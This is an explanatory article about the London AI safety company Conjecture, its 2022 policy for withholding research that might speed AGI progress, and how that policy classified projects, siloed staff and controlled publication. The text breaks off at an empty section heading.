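# Conjecture's infohazard policy and its cognitive emulation agenda

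## Conjecture, infohazards and the case for withholding safety research

Conjecture was a London AI safety company that launched in April 2022. Its chief executive announced its end in March 2026. It did alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. In July 2022 the company published a policy for withholding findings that might speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Seven months later it announced a new main research programme, cognitive emulation (CoEm). The goal, according to the company's summary reproduced by Longterm Wiki, was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". Conjecture made that goal public but withheld most of the technical plan, so outsiders had little basis for judging the programme.

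### The company

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture. Some accounts date the founding to late 2021, when the company had four employees, and others to March 2022. Conjecture announced itself publicly on 8 April 2022 in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (Conjecture, 2022).

Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum describes it as a decentralised collective of volunteers building and open-sourcing large language models. Leahy and Black had started EleutherAI with Leo Gao in July 2020, at first to reproduce GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had not released. In February 2022, two months before Conjecture's launch, EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B for free. As far as it knew, this was the largest model of its kind that anyone could download. Alfour, by contrast, had run Marigold, a firm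 of more than 30 people that developed core software for the Tezos cryptocurrency.

The founders set up Conjecture as a for-profit company with products. They argued that this would let them raise money quickly while staying free to do alignment research, and that having many investors to choose from would let them pick ones who supported the mission. Their backers included Nat Friedman (a former chief executive of GitHub), Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison (the founders of Stripe), Arthur Breitman, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and had at least 22 staff by June 2023. Its first product, a transcription tool named Verbalize, came out in early 2023.

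Investors had little say in how the company behaved. Answering questions under Conjecture's launch post, Leahy reported holding the only board seat and wrote that the founders had a supermajority of the voting shares. They intended to keep both indefinitely.

Chin Ze Shen's *Conjecture (org)* lists three initial research directions: new ways of reasoning about large language models, mechanistic interpretability at scale, and the history and philosophy of alignment. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. The company planned to post regularly on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. But its publication model was "non-disclosure-by-default", meaning that staff would review each piece of work before anyone outside saw it, and that Conjecture would not normally release its models.

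Readers asked about the contrast with EleutherAI. Leahy replied that EleutherAI had never released everything and would not, for instance, have released a model that surpassed the state of the art. It had also run into trouble because a public, open community has few ways to contain a risky discovery once a member has made one. Leahy wrote that a good policy at Conjecture would aim to make any spreading of information "more intentional", not simply to make publication as hard as possible.

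### What an infohazard is

The term "infohazard" in Conjecture's policy goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom set aside false information, though it can also do harm. In later use, "infohazard" often means the dangerous information itself.

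Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of the forms matter for AI research. A *data hazard* is a specific dangerous item, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that can be enough for a capable developer to act on without such detail. Sometimes just showing that a thing is possible is enough, as with the nuclear bomb. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public, which helps people looking for ways to do harm narrow their search. Conjecture's policy covered attention hazards too, and treated even the company's interest in a published technique for faster training as something to hide.

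In its *Internal Infohazard Policy* of 29 July 2022, Conjecture observed that people were using "infohazard" in two senses. One is information that harms the person who hears it, "such that you would rather not hear it". The other is information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads or falls into the wrong hands.

Examples of the first sense come mostly from fiction. *Can Knowledge Hurt You?*, a 2025 explainer, recounts a 2020 lecture in which Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute called these "direct information hazards". The explainer gives the example of the Monty Python sketch about a joke so funny that whoever hears it dies laughing.

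The second sense covers information that causes damage when many people know it. Two weeks before Conjecture's policy appeared, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* that such information usually *helps* the individual who learns it. An engineer who hears of a cheaper way to train neural networks benefits, as does the next engineer, while the risk from faster progress falls on everybody. This kind of information is harder to manage because self-interest does nothing to stop its spread. Yudkowsky worried that using a single word for both senses made an ordinary problem of side effects sound mystical, and he settled on "exfohazard" for the second. In April 2023 Orthogonal, another small alignment group, announced that it would be cautious about "exfohazards" and called Conjecture's policy "a sensible precedent". Conjecture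 itself kept the older word but used it only for information that speeds up progress towards AGI. Its definition did not cover damage to the company's reputation.

### How safety research turns up capabilities insights

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to train. Leahy thought that anyone doing serious work on the alignment of current systems was "almost guaranteed" to contribute to it. Language models are limited partly because they do not reliably do what their users want. A model that writes good code but fails to follow half its instructions is a poor product, and a researcher who fixes this has both done alignment work and improved the product.

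Interpretability offers another route, since a person who understands why a network works is better placed to design the next one. The example that people in the field argued over is *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a December 2022 paper that introduced an architecture called H3. Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each word in a text with the others. For a text of *n* words, computation grows as *n*², so a text ten times as long takes a hundred times as much computation. H3 relies instead on a state space model, which carries a running summary forward through the text. Its computation grows as *n* log *n*, so going from 1,000 words to 10,000 multiplies it by about 13.

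The link to safety research is a paper on "induction heads" by researchers at Anthropic, an AI company that also does safety work. Induction heads are components inside attention-based models that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. A designer who knows that attention does this also knows one thing that any replacement for attention must be able to do. According to the LessWrong post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the H3 researchers and the team behind a successor architecture, Hyena, both wrote that the induction-heads paper had inspired their work.

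H3 came out five months after Conjecture's policy, so it was not part of the company's evidence, but it fits what Leahy had predicted. A skeptical commenter on the case study wrote that researchers had credited interpretability for capabilities advances before, but that they knew of none that had lasted as models grew, because extra structure that people build into neural networks rarely does. The commenter conceded that this record is weak comfort, because if very few advances last, a short history contains little information about the rare one that does, and that one could matter a great deal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, similarly found that interpretability had historically had little effect on capabilities, but listed recent exceptions, including architectures inspired by induction heads and some gains in efficiency. Safety work clearly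 can lead to capabilities advances, but nobody has shown that it often does.

### The argument for withholding

Conjecture claimed that its own projects would produce such insights. In its policy, it argued that spreading them would be bad because AGI was not many years off, companies were already racing to build it, and hardly anyone listened to the organisations that cared about safety. On this view, alignment must be solved before AGI arrives, so anything that brings AGI closer leaves less time to solve it.

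One objection is that the same insight may also help alignment. A commenter under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* answered that any advance in understanding networks can serve either purpose, but alignment is the harder problem and has fewer people working on it, so capabilities will usually benefit first. This is probably the crux of the argument. Another commenter noted that if capabilities progress is easy, that may be because there are many ways to achieve it, in which case one more adds little. A workable approach to alignment, which nobody has yet, could be worth far more. Which commenter is right depends on the particular finding, and a general policy has to be written without knowing what that finding will be.

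Conjecture responded to that uncertainty with caution by default. The company wrote that some leaks would do little harm and others a lot, and that usually nobody can tell beforehand which is which. Publication is also irreversible, while a company can still release later what it withholds today. Both points favour waiting, at least when delay does little harm. They are weaker for a company that expects AGI within a few years, as Conjecture did, because a safety result that comes out late may be of no use.

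There remains the question of why a company should keep secrets from its own staff. Here the policy turns to arithmetic. Suppose each person who knows the company's secrets has a probability *p* of keeping all of them, and that people leak independently of one another. Then the chance that *k* people all stay silent is *p* to the power *k*. For 30 people Conjecture gave these figures, to which the same formula adds a column for a group of five:

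| Chance that one person keeps every secret | Chance that all 5 do | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

The assumption of independence is crude, since colleagues pick up one another's habits, and Conjecture did not say where its probabilities came from. Still, it is hard to dispute that a secret is more likely to leak as more people know it. Even if each employee is 95% reliable, a secret told to the whole company will probably get out. Conjecture's rules therefore sorted projects by who was allowed to know about them.

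Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. Conjecture's awkward solution, set out in its *Information Hazard Policy*, was to tell staff not to volunteer that they were keeping a secret, but to admit it and explain why if anyone asked directly.

### The ordinary case for publishing

Scientists normally presume that research should be shared openly, and AI researchers have held to this more firmly than those in most fields. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) cites the backlash against a closed-access journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the growing number of conferences that require code and data. It argues that openness spreads the benefits of research more widely and lets researchers build on one another's work. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific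 Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, adds that openness lets outsiders see some of what happens inside laboratories, which they need in order to hold laboratories accountable for the safety of their projects.

Conjecture accepted much of this. It wrote in its policy that sharing information is critical for coordination and that talking to many people about one's work "helps a lot". It added that nearly all ideas serve as input to other people's thinking and have no value unless someone shares them. Others in the field thought these benefits outweighed the danger. One interpretability researcher who commented on the H3 case thought the subject was still far from dangerous and that barriers to publishing would badly harm the growth of a very valuable academic field.

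Most organisations with the same worry settled somewhere in between. OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible malicious uses. The LessWrong thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) infohazard policies* includes a statement from Anthropic, which weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. A commenter there believed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment group, also leaned towards not publishing. Conjecture differed by writing its rules down in detail and publishing them.

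### Timeline

- **8 April 2022:** Conjecture launches publicly.
- **29 July 2022:** It publishes its infohazard policy.
- **25 February 2023:** It announces cognitive emulation as its new main safety proposal.
- **12 June 2023:** Anonymous critics publish a long assessment of the company, arguing among other things that outsiders cannot evaluate the new agenda.
- **March 2026:** Leahy announces that the Conjecture project is drawing to a close and joins ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit, as its US director.

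## How the policy classified information and controlled who heard it

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* reproduces the company's working document word for word, with the reasoning behind it and six example situations for staff. The rules applied to employees, interns and outside collaborators from July 2022. Conjecture published them partly to hold itself to them ("shame on us if we break this principle"). It also hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, because two groups can talk more freely when each knows what the other may pass on. In November 2022 Conjecture reported that no other organisation had publicly committed to such a policy, and that it knew of only one that had privately adopted one.

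### Scope

The policy applied to "direct infohazards related to AGI Capabilities". If Conjecture later wanted to hide anything else, it would have to extend the scope explicitly. Conjecture gave five examples of leaks that staff should presume to be hazardous:

1. code that trains neural networks faster;
2. a new technique that trains them faster;
3. a new and specific theory that leads to such techniques;
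4. the fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed a published technique for faster training;
5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in doing so.

Conjecture considered the first three obvious. The last two are what Bostrom calls attention hazards, because the methods are already public and the only secret is which ones Conjecture thinks are worth trying.

All five examples are about the speed of training. If an employee had found a way to make an already trained model better at long-term planning, that would plainly have counted as AGI capabilities, but it would not have resembled any of the examples. The employee would have had to reason from the general heading alone.

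The policy was meant to prevent leaks, particularly accidental ones. Conjecture left defence against spies to later policies and omitted its information security procedures from the published text.

### Levels, projects and lists

Each project had one of three disclosure levels.

| Level | Who may know | Where they may discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list, who may include people outside Conjecture | Only with others on the list |
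| Private | One or more groups, such as all of Conjecture, or Conjecture and another alignment organisation | In conversation or in small, closed channels, but never in a paper or forum post |
| Public | Anyone | Anywhere, with discretion |

Conjecture called the groups at the private level "fuzzy" because it had no time to record every conversation with every outside researcher. It accepted this vagueness so that it could collaborate, but asked staff to use the private level sparingly and to make information secret or public where they could. Public information was anything an employee could tell their mother, including every post on a research forum.

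Conjecture kept an access document for each secret or private project, listing the people who knew about the project and anything they had agreed to share more widely. Only project members could open it. The company conceded that these documents were a minor security risk but thought they were necessary for coordination. Project leaders were to check them every quarter.

Whitelisting meant agreeing to share something more widely. Everything related to a secret project was secret unless the people who knew the secret had whitelisted it in writing. Passing on anything they had not whitelisted was a breach, however trivial it looked. A whitelisted fact moved only one level, from secret to private, so it still could not appear in a paper.

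Under the policy, a label could apply to a repository (a folder in which programmers keep code), a project or an idea. Conjecture preferred to label repositories and projects. Ideas are hard to keep track of, and a person can keep one secret more easily than a hundred, so the company wanted a small number of large packages. It acknowledged that a large package would also include harmless material. If one of a project's twenty results is dangerous, the other nineteen become secret too, and somebody has to whitelist each one before a colleague can hear about it.

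### What started out secret

At the start of a project, its leader and the infohazard coordinator, Leahy, chose its level together. By default, any new technical or conceptual project should start as secret if it "seems like it could conceivably lead to capabilities progress". Anyone could also ask Leahy to start a project as a secret, and he was expected to agree unless he raised an objection showing that the matter was too complicated to accept immediately.

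This default differs from the "non-disclosure-by-default" that Conjecture had announced at its launch in April. The April rule applied to publishing work on any subject, while the July default covered only projects that might advance capabilities. Other projects could be public from their first day. But the July default was much stricter about the projects it did cover, because it also kept them from most of the company's own staff. Conjecture could still publish under both rules, and in November 2022 it promised to publish faster and in rougher form while keeping infohazardous information in its silos.

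The July default was narrower, but how much narrower in practice depends on how staff read the word "conceivably". Almost any finding about how neural networks work could conceivably help someone build better ones, so a literal reading would have made most of Conjecture's technical research secret at the outset. The company published interpretability research in 2022, so staff either read the word less literally or lifted the secrecy afterwards.

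Ideas not yet assessed had a vaguer status. In a list of recommended practices, Conjecture advised employees to treat a potentially hazardous idea as hazardous until they had checked with their project leader. It described such ideas as private by default and wanted staff to turn them into formal secrets as quickly as possible.

### Talking and writing

Within the company, the rule was "need to know". An employee could tell colleagues that they worked on secret projects, but nothing more. Ideally, people who did not need to know would not learn how many secret projects there were or who worked on them. Conjecture did not want employees to be penalized socially for keeping secrets or to gain prestige from having access to them, and pointed out that a junior engineer might know a secret that a senior engineer did not.

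Three of the example situations deal with outsiders. In one, a researcher from another organisation asks an employee at a conference what Conjecture is working on. Conjecture suggested describing the public projects and any private ones the researcher's group already knew about. The employee could add that there were others the company did not discuss. In another, somebody at an informal gathering mentions an exciting idea close to the employee's secret project, and the two may not meet again soon. The employee may listen and find out how far the other person has got, but may not share anything in return. Adding someone to a secret takes time, and Conjecture regarded the delay as "a feature and not a bug". In the third, a stranger is openly discussing something very similar to a secret project. An employee who is confident of giving nothing away may go over and raise the risks. Anyone less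 sure should go to the project leader and the coordinator first.

These suggestions conflict slightly on candour. Staff were to be open about having secrets if anyone asked directly, but the recommended practices also describe it as usually easier and safer to avoid implying that any infohazards exist and to talk about other work. Employees can do both if nobody asks directly, but they must decide on the spot how direct a question is. A commenter under the policy suggested that the company could approve some statements about its work in advance, after checking what they gave away, and let employees rehearse them. Another asked how to convince a friend that AGI is close. The best evidence for this is often about capabilities, and the policy has no example of such a conversation.

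For secret and private projects, staff were to share information by word of mouth and keep it out of messages and documents when possible. Conjecture recognised that writing is better for coordination, since many people can read the same page and absorb it more easily than speech. But writing leaves traces, often without the writer's knowledge. For example, Google Docs keeps a file's editing history, so a reader can recover a paragraph that the writer deleted before sharing it. Conjecture told staff to share view-only versions with specific people, and to share documents with other organisations only rarely.

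### How much silos help

The leak figures given earlier show the danger of telling everyone. For example, if 30 people are each 95% reliable, there is a 21% chance that they all stay silent. Estimating how much dividing people into silos reduces that danger takes a further step.

Suppose a company of 30 people has six secrets, each person has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, and anyone who leaks reveals everything they know. If everyone knows all six secrets, the chance that at least one person leaks them is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, so the average number of leaked secrets is 6 × 0.79, or about 4.7. If the same people are split into six groups of five, each with one secret, the chance that a given group leaks is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the average falls to 6 × 0.23, or about 1.4.

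| Chance that one person keeps every secret | Average leaks, open company | Average leaks, six silos |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 95% | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 2.5 |

The chance that at least one secret leaks is the same in both companies, about 79% at 95% reliability, because each still has 30 people who know a secret. Silos reduce the damage, cutting the chance of losing all six secrets from 79% to about 1 in 7,500. They help most when people are already reliable. The average number of secrets leaked falls more than fivefold at 99% reliability, but only a little more than twofold at 90%.

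That comparison leaves out the coordinator, who belongs to every silo. If the coordinator is a sixth member of each silo and as reliable as everyone else, the average number of leaks rises only from 1.4 to 1.6. But the chance that all six secrets leak rises from 1 in 7,500 to about 1 in 20, because the coordinator alone can now reveal all of them.

All of these figures assume that people leak independently of one another. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review of how AI companies might handle sensitive findings, make the same calculation and state the assumption openly. They cite Conjecture's policy as one of the first attempts at internal rules of this kind. (One of their numbers is a slip. If 100 people each have a 99.5% chance of keeping a secret, the chance of a leak is 39%. The 60% they give is roughly the chance that nobody leaks.)

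Conjecture's own text gives reasons to doubt the assumption. A carelessly shared file exposes a project whether two people know about it or twenty. Colleagues work under the same pressures, and a frightening project frightens all its members at once. When lapses are correlated, complete silence is more likely than the formula suggests, but leaks tend to involve several people at once. In the extreme case, where either everyone talks or nobody does, 30 people who are each 95% reliable would all stay silent 95% of the time, and silos would make no difference.

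Silos may also make people less reliable at keeping secrets. Conjecture wrote that people who feel stressed or isolated are more likely to break secrecy, and that these feelings matter as much as the number of people who know. Most of its employees were young and many had moved to Britain from abroad, so they socialized mostly with colleagues and spent much of that time talking about work. The company listed circumstances that raise the risk, including having a secret project as one's main work and having trusted friends outside the silo.

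As long as leaks are at least partly independent, the stress of siloing would have to make people much less reliable to cancel the benefit of silos. If siloing lowered everyone's reliability from 95% to 90%, the six groups would leak 2.5 secrets on average instead of 1.4, still far fewer than the open company's 4.7. Reliability would have to fall to about 74% before the silos leaked as many.

Conjecture considered some ways to ease the strain but promised none of them. It might avoid assigning people only to secret projects, or put colleagues who were used to confiding in each other in the same silo. It might also add a trusted friend to a project for emotional support and tell them the broad outline but none of the technical details. Adding a person increases the risk of a leak, but in a group of five people who are each 95% reliable, a sixth offsets this risk if their presence makes everyone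 about one percentage point more reliable.

The formula also leaves out time. Conjecture noted that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, so a company that expects AGI soon has less to worry about from leaks. A person with a 95% chance of keeping a secret for one year has only a 77% chance of keeping it for five, if the yearly risk stays the same.

### One finding, step by step

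A hypothetical case shows how the rules work together. A researcher on a public interpretability project suspects that a third of a language model's attention heads, the components that compare words with one another, learn nothing useful in the first half of training. If so, a developer could leave those heads out until the second half and train the model more cheaply. The researcher has not yet run any experiments.

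The researcher's suspicion alone is enough to trigger the policy. The idea is close to Conjecture's third example, a theory that leads to faster training, so the researcher should discuss it privately with the project leader or the coordinator rather than post it in the team's chat. One of Conjecture's example situations is almost exactly this case. There, Conjecture suggested splitting off a secret project to find out how dangerous the idea is, while the original project continues in public.

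The leader of the new project and the coordinator then work out what information the project covers, in what forms it already exists, who knows about it and who should, and which level to give it. For example, the researcher may have a page of notes and have mentioned the idea to a colleague at lunch. The notes move to a folder that only the project's members can open. The access document names the researcher, the project leader, the coordinator and the colleague, who knows about the project but may never work on it. The members might whitelist one harmless sentence, such as "the researcher is studying how attention heads develop". That sentence is then private, and the rest of Conjecture may hear it if the access document names the whole company as the group.

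The researcher soon needs an engineer to run a large training experiment. Any project member may propose a new member, but must first discuss it with the project leader and then tell the other members. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also veto a choice that all the members support. The procedure is looser for a private project. The employee who wants to tell someone about it checks whether anyone in that person's group already knows, discusses the risks, makes clear which groups have access, and afterwards tells colleagues at Conjecture about the conversation.

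Meanwhile, the rest of the original team works without knowing the idea. They may design experiments that the hidden result would have shown to be pointless, and they cannot point out an obvious mistake in it. Beren (2023), who had worked at Conjecture, writes from experience in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* that people who cannot tell colleagues what they are working on become isolated and lose the chance to find errors by explaining a problem aloud.

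If a researcher accidentally told a friend at another company about an idea covered by the policy and later realised the mistake, Conjecture advised telling the project leader and the coordinator before going back to the friend. Asking the friend to keep quiet would reveal that the idea matters, and Conjecture thought such cases too varied for a general rule. It distinguished these mistakes from deliberate leaks, which led to dismissal.

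The project's level then depends on the experiment's result. If training is cheaper without the heads, the work stays secret. If the heads matter from the start and removing them saves nothing, the members can seek to make the project public. Conjecture also allowed for a finding so dangerous that the original public project would have to become secret too, although outsiders would already know it existed.

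### Judging whether an idea is hazardous

Nearly every step in that case depends on somebody's estimate of how dangerous the idea is. A LessWrong reader who wanted help making that estimate complained that Conjecture had written a process document instead. The reader noted that, beyond the five examples, the decision seemed to rest on the judgement of project leads and the coordinator, unless there was another, secret document.

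The objection is largely right, but two of the example situations partly answer it. In both, an employee on a public project has an idea for some experiments. In the first, the employee worries that the experiments may improve capabilities, and Conjecture advised assuming the risk was real until someone had looked into it. In the second, the employee thinks the probability of improving capabilities is very small but above zero. Conjecture wrote that "a policy should be practical" and allowed the employee to discuss the idea without treating it as secret if the probability was low and the idea would help alignment.

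This softens the default considerably, since a very unlikely outcome is still conceivable. But Conjecture did not say how low the probability had to be or how to estimate it, and it sent anyone with doubts back to the first situation. So an anxious employee and a relaxed one could follow the text and reach opposite decisions about the same idea. Conjecture knew the guidance was thin, and in the original post it promised to return to the default after some months and write better guidelines for assigning levels. The shorter version on Conjecture's website contains neither the promise nor the guidelines.

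To help fill the gap, Wasil and colleagues drew up a questionnaire for researchers to complete before a company shares a finding. The questions include whether the finding would have made it easier for their own company to build AGI if a rival had released it first, how much incautious developers would gain from it, and whether showing it only to selected safety researchers would bring most of the benefit. The questionnaire makes researchers write down their reasons, which others can then dispute, but it does not determine whether to share the finding. Wasil and colleagues warn that staff may fill it in as a formality and change nothing.

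For interpretability, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* sorts findings by type. Foundational insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. Techniques for detecting what a model represents carry less, and further examples of a known phenomenon carry very little. By that standard, the invented finding about attention heads deserves caution, but most of the routine work around it does not. The post recommends showing risky work to a small trusted circle first and publishing the rest widely. This resembles Conjecture's levels, but staff can start classifying a finding by identifying its type.

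Beren argues for a much stricter standard, under which people should call something infohazardous only with strong empirical evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at NeurIPS (a leading machine learning conference), works on real systems at scale, is not already known in the field, and has no implications for safety. Conjecture's fourth and fifth examples would fail the third condition because they concern published techniques. The last condition would exempt most interpretability research, including the finding about attention heads, because knowing how a model learns is also useful for safety.

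One reply to Beren was that it is a mistake to wait for evidence from large systems, because if AGI needs a new approach, the early steps towards it will look unimpressive, as the first rockets would have beside working aeroplanes. That is a good reason not to demand proof at scale, but it does little to defend the word "conceivably", because it gives no way to tell promising early ideas from the many that will fail. For the attention heads, Conjecture would have learned more from a quick test on a small model than from either rule, but the policy allowed such a test only after the idea had become a secret.

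## Who could lift secrecy, and who enforced it

The researcher with the idea about attention heads could have made it a secret project simply by asking Leahy. Publishing it later would have taken the consent of every project member, of Leahy, and of most of a group of reviewers outside the company. Conjecture set different conditions for each change of level:

| Change | Who had to agree |
|---|---|
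| New project starts as secret | Anyone could ask, and Leahy accepted by default |
| Secret to private | Every project member and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every project member, and a "strong majority" of outside "trusted sources" |
| Private or public to secret | The coordinator and usually the project leader, after the proposer had made the case |
| Public to private | Conjecture advised against it |

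Anyone could propose a change. The rules gave no direct route from secret to public, so a secret project had to pass both votes. In one example, though, Conjecture wrote as if a secret project that proved safe could become public directly.

The imbalance exists because information can't be recalled once it is public, and Conjecture warned that relabelling it as secret could draw attention to it. When a private project became secret, the company was to tell everyone who already had access, if feasible, and have them read the policy. Secrecy was therefore easy to obtain only at the start of a project, and anyone who wanted it later had to argue for it.

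### The arithmetic of unanimity

A unanimous vote is harder to win in a large group for the same reason a secret is harder to keep in one. Suppose each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a release. The table applies the leak formula to such votes, and its last column shows how much would change if the rule allowed one objection.

| People voting | Chance that all agree | Chance that at most one objects |
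|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% |
| 28 | 5% | 22% |

A commenter on the policy pointed out that the more people at Conjecture know a secret, the harder it is to reclassify it as private, which would share it with the whole company. If 28 of 30 employees know the secret, reclassifying it would tell only two more people and hardly raise the risk of a leak. But all 28 must agree, which in this example happens one time in twenty. The commenter called this a minor bug and wanted a rule under which the difficulty grew more slowly with the size of the group.

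How much the flaw in requiring unanimity matters depends on how often people object. Researchers usually want others to see their work, and colleagues can persuade each other. If ten people each agree 99% of the time, independently, they are unanimous about 90% of the time. But the projects that most needed a vote were the ones that looked dangerous, and at least one cautious member was likely to object to those. Conjecture did not require objectors to give reasons.

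Adding people to a secret one at a time was easier than changing its level. Leahy had the final word if a member objected to a newcomer, but he could not overrule an objection to a change of level. One member could therefore stop a project from becoming private but could not stop Leahy from admitting the rest of the company person by person. Conjecture probably did not intend this. It did try to limit his power to keep people out. If all the members wanted to admit someone, he was supposed to use his veto only if he had private information that made it a bad idea.

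### The outside reviewers

When it launched in April 2022, Conjecture planned to ask alignment researchers elsewhere whether it should publish each piece of work. The July policy limited this outside review to the last step, from private to public. Conjecture named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of reviewers it was considering. All four had commented on the policy before it came out. The company wrote that it was contacting people and would add their names once they confirmed, and it asked readers to suggest others.

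Conjecture did not name anyone who accepted in any published version of the policy. It reposted the policy on its website with the same four examples and the same note about reaching out, and both were still there in August 2026, five months after Leahy announced the company's end. In the shorter version on the site, Conjecture dropped the names and the note but kept the requirement for a strong majority. That version still refers to a list of "Trusted Sources" above, although there is none. Conjecture also did not mention a panel in its November 2022 retrospective, which covers the infohazard policy. It may have formed one without announcing it, since reviewers can have good reasons for staying anonymous.

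Without a panel, the rule, read literally, would have prevented any private project from becoming public. Conjecture did publish research in 2022, so either that work was public from the start or the company settled for informal advice.

Conjecture also didn't define "strong majority." If it meant three of four reviewers, and each voter approved 90% of proposals, the panel would have passed 95% of them, while a unanimous vote of four project members would have passed 66%. The reviewers were probably less likely to vote down a proposal than the project's own members were, and more likely to delay one than to reject it.

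A commenter who worked at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, expected consultations that should take days to take months, and suggested that reviewers commit in advance to answering within, say, one month. Lightcone often assumed that all outside parties would be too slow for it and tried to avoid waiting for them. The commenter also opposed deciding by consensus in any organisation that needs to move fast, and thought one person should own the decision or, failing that, a group of a certain size should be able to veto it.

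In the policy, Conjecture defended the slow process of adding someone to a secret as deliberate. That defense is reasonable for a dangerous finding but weak for the harmless results that a large secret package also contains, which had to go through the same votes unless the members whitelisted them. Delays also became a bigger problem later in 2022, when Conjecture decided that its long projects had been a mistake and moved to much shorter research cycles.

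Beren doubts that a panel of trusted insiders can handle these reviews at all, arguing that such a group gets overloaded with requests and that most of the insights a young field needs will come from people outside the panel. Beren's example is Einstein, a patent clerk who would have discovered nothing if physics had circulated only among professors at a few elite universities. The example is a stronger argument against secrecy across a whole field than against one company's use of four reviewers, but the overload problem applies to both.

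Conjecture's panel also came in very late. Beren describes many times hearing about a supposedly very hazardous idea, then learning what it was and recognising it from literature published years earlier, where it had produced mixed results. People who think an idea is dangerous rarely search the literature for it, because they do not intend to pursue it. An outside expert could often have spotted the duplication in minutes. Under Conjecture's rules, members could admit such an expert to a secret project individually, but they did not have to consult anyone outside until they had all agreed to publish, so an idea they still thought dangerous would never reach the panel.

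### The coordinator

Conjecture gave two reasons for having a coordinator with access to every secret and private project. Staff needed someone to discuss doubtful cases with and to set consistent standards, and whoever ran the company needed "a map of what we are working on", including what it was deliberately not working on. On a joint project with another organisation, each side's coordinator had access, and the two sides were to choose one or more mutually trusted people to decide on publication.

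Leahy's powers included:

- choosing each new project's level together with its leader;
- blocking a move from secret to private;
- settling disputes about new members, and vetoing newcomers whom all the members wanted;
- deciding whether a leak was deliberate.

He had to follow the same whitelisting rules as everyone else. For instance, he could not tell his co-founders about a secret project unless they were on its list.

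The original policy named Gabriel Alfour, then Sid Black, then a colleague called Adam as Leahy's successors. The shorter version replaced the names with job titles in one place (chief executive, two other executives, research leads) but kept them in another. Only a project's members could open its access document, and Conjecture did not explain how a successor would learn the secrets. If Leahy had suddenly become unavailable, Alfour would have taken over without a list of what he had to coordinate, unless Leahy had left him one.

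The Lightcone commenter worried about speed here too, because a busy person with power over many projects slows them all down. The commenter proposed deadlines for the coordinator:

- an answer on the same day to anyone asking whether they may share a private project with a particular person;
- an answer within two days on adding a collaborator to a secret project;
- an opinion within five working days on a change of level, followed within two weeks of the request by either a refusal or a plan for making the change.

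Otherwise, the commenter predicted, a Conjecture project would one day finish two months late because its members had been waiting for permission to talk to people who could have helped. Conjecture set no deadlines in the policy.

### Leaks, dismissal and intent

Conjecture asked current and future employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy. A deliberate leak meant immediate dismissal, for senior leaders as well as junior staff. The company was more forgiving of mistakes, especially in the first few months, because it wanted people to report them quickly and help it improve the rules. It promised not to fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith, except where the leak was particularly egregious.

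Much therefore depended on whether a leak was intentional, and Leahy could decide that alone. The policy required him to be open about the decision with everyone who knew the secret, and Conjecture argued that his reputation was at stake. This is a weak check in a small silo. If a project has three members, including Leahy and the accused, only one other person can judge whether the verdict was fair. A dismissed employee could not dispute the verdict in public without risking a second breach.

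If Leahy came under suspicion, Alfour would judge the case, again in view of everyone who knew the secret. Conjecture said it might also bring in outside reviewers from its unpublished list of trusted sources. It is unclear how Alfour would have enforced a verdict against Leahy, who held the only board seat. The founders together had a supermajority of the votes, but Conjecture did not describe how they would use it in such a case.

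Conjecture relied on reputation alone to enforce secrecy with other organisations. Anyone who leaked an agreed secret would have their name "forever tarnished", and Conjecture thought this was enough while the alignment field was small.

### Reviewing the rules

The whole company was to meet every quarter to discuss the policy. Employees could report what had gone well and badly, and could suggest changes to the document at any time. The meeting was to focus on unclear or contradictory passages and on adding rules that promote safety, and Conjecture did not ask employees to look for rules to drop.

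No one had to check whether old secrets still needed protection. Project leaders reviewed the lists of members and whitelisted facts, but a project's level stayed the same until somebody proposed a change and won the vote. If a competitor published the same finding a year later, the project would remain secret by default. It was also hard to complain about a particular case at the review, because an employee who thought a secret project was a mistake could not describe it to the others present.

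### The strain of keeping secrets

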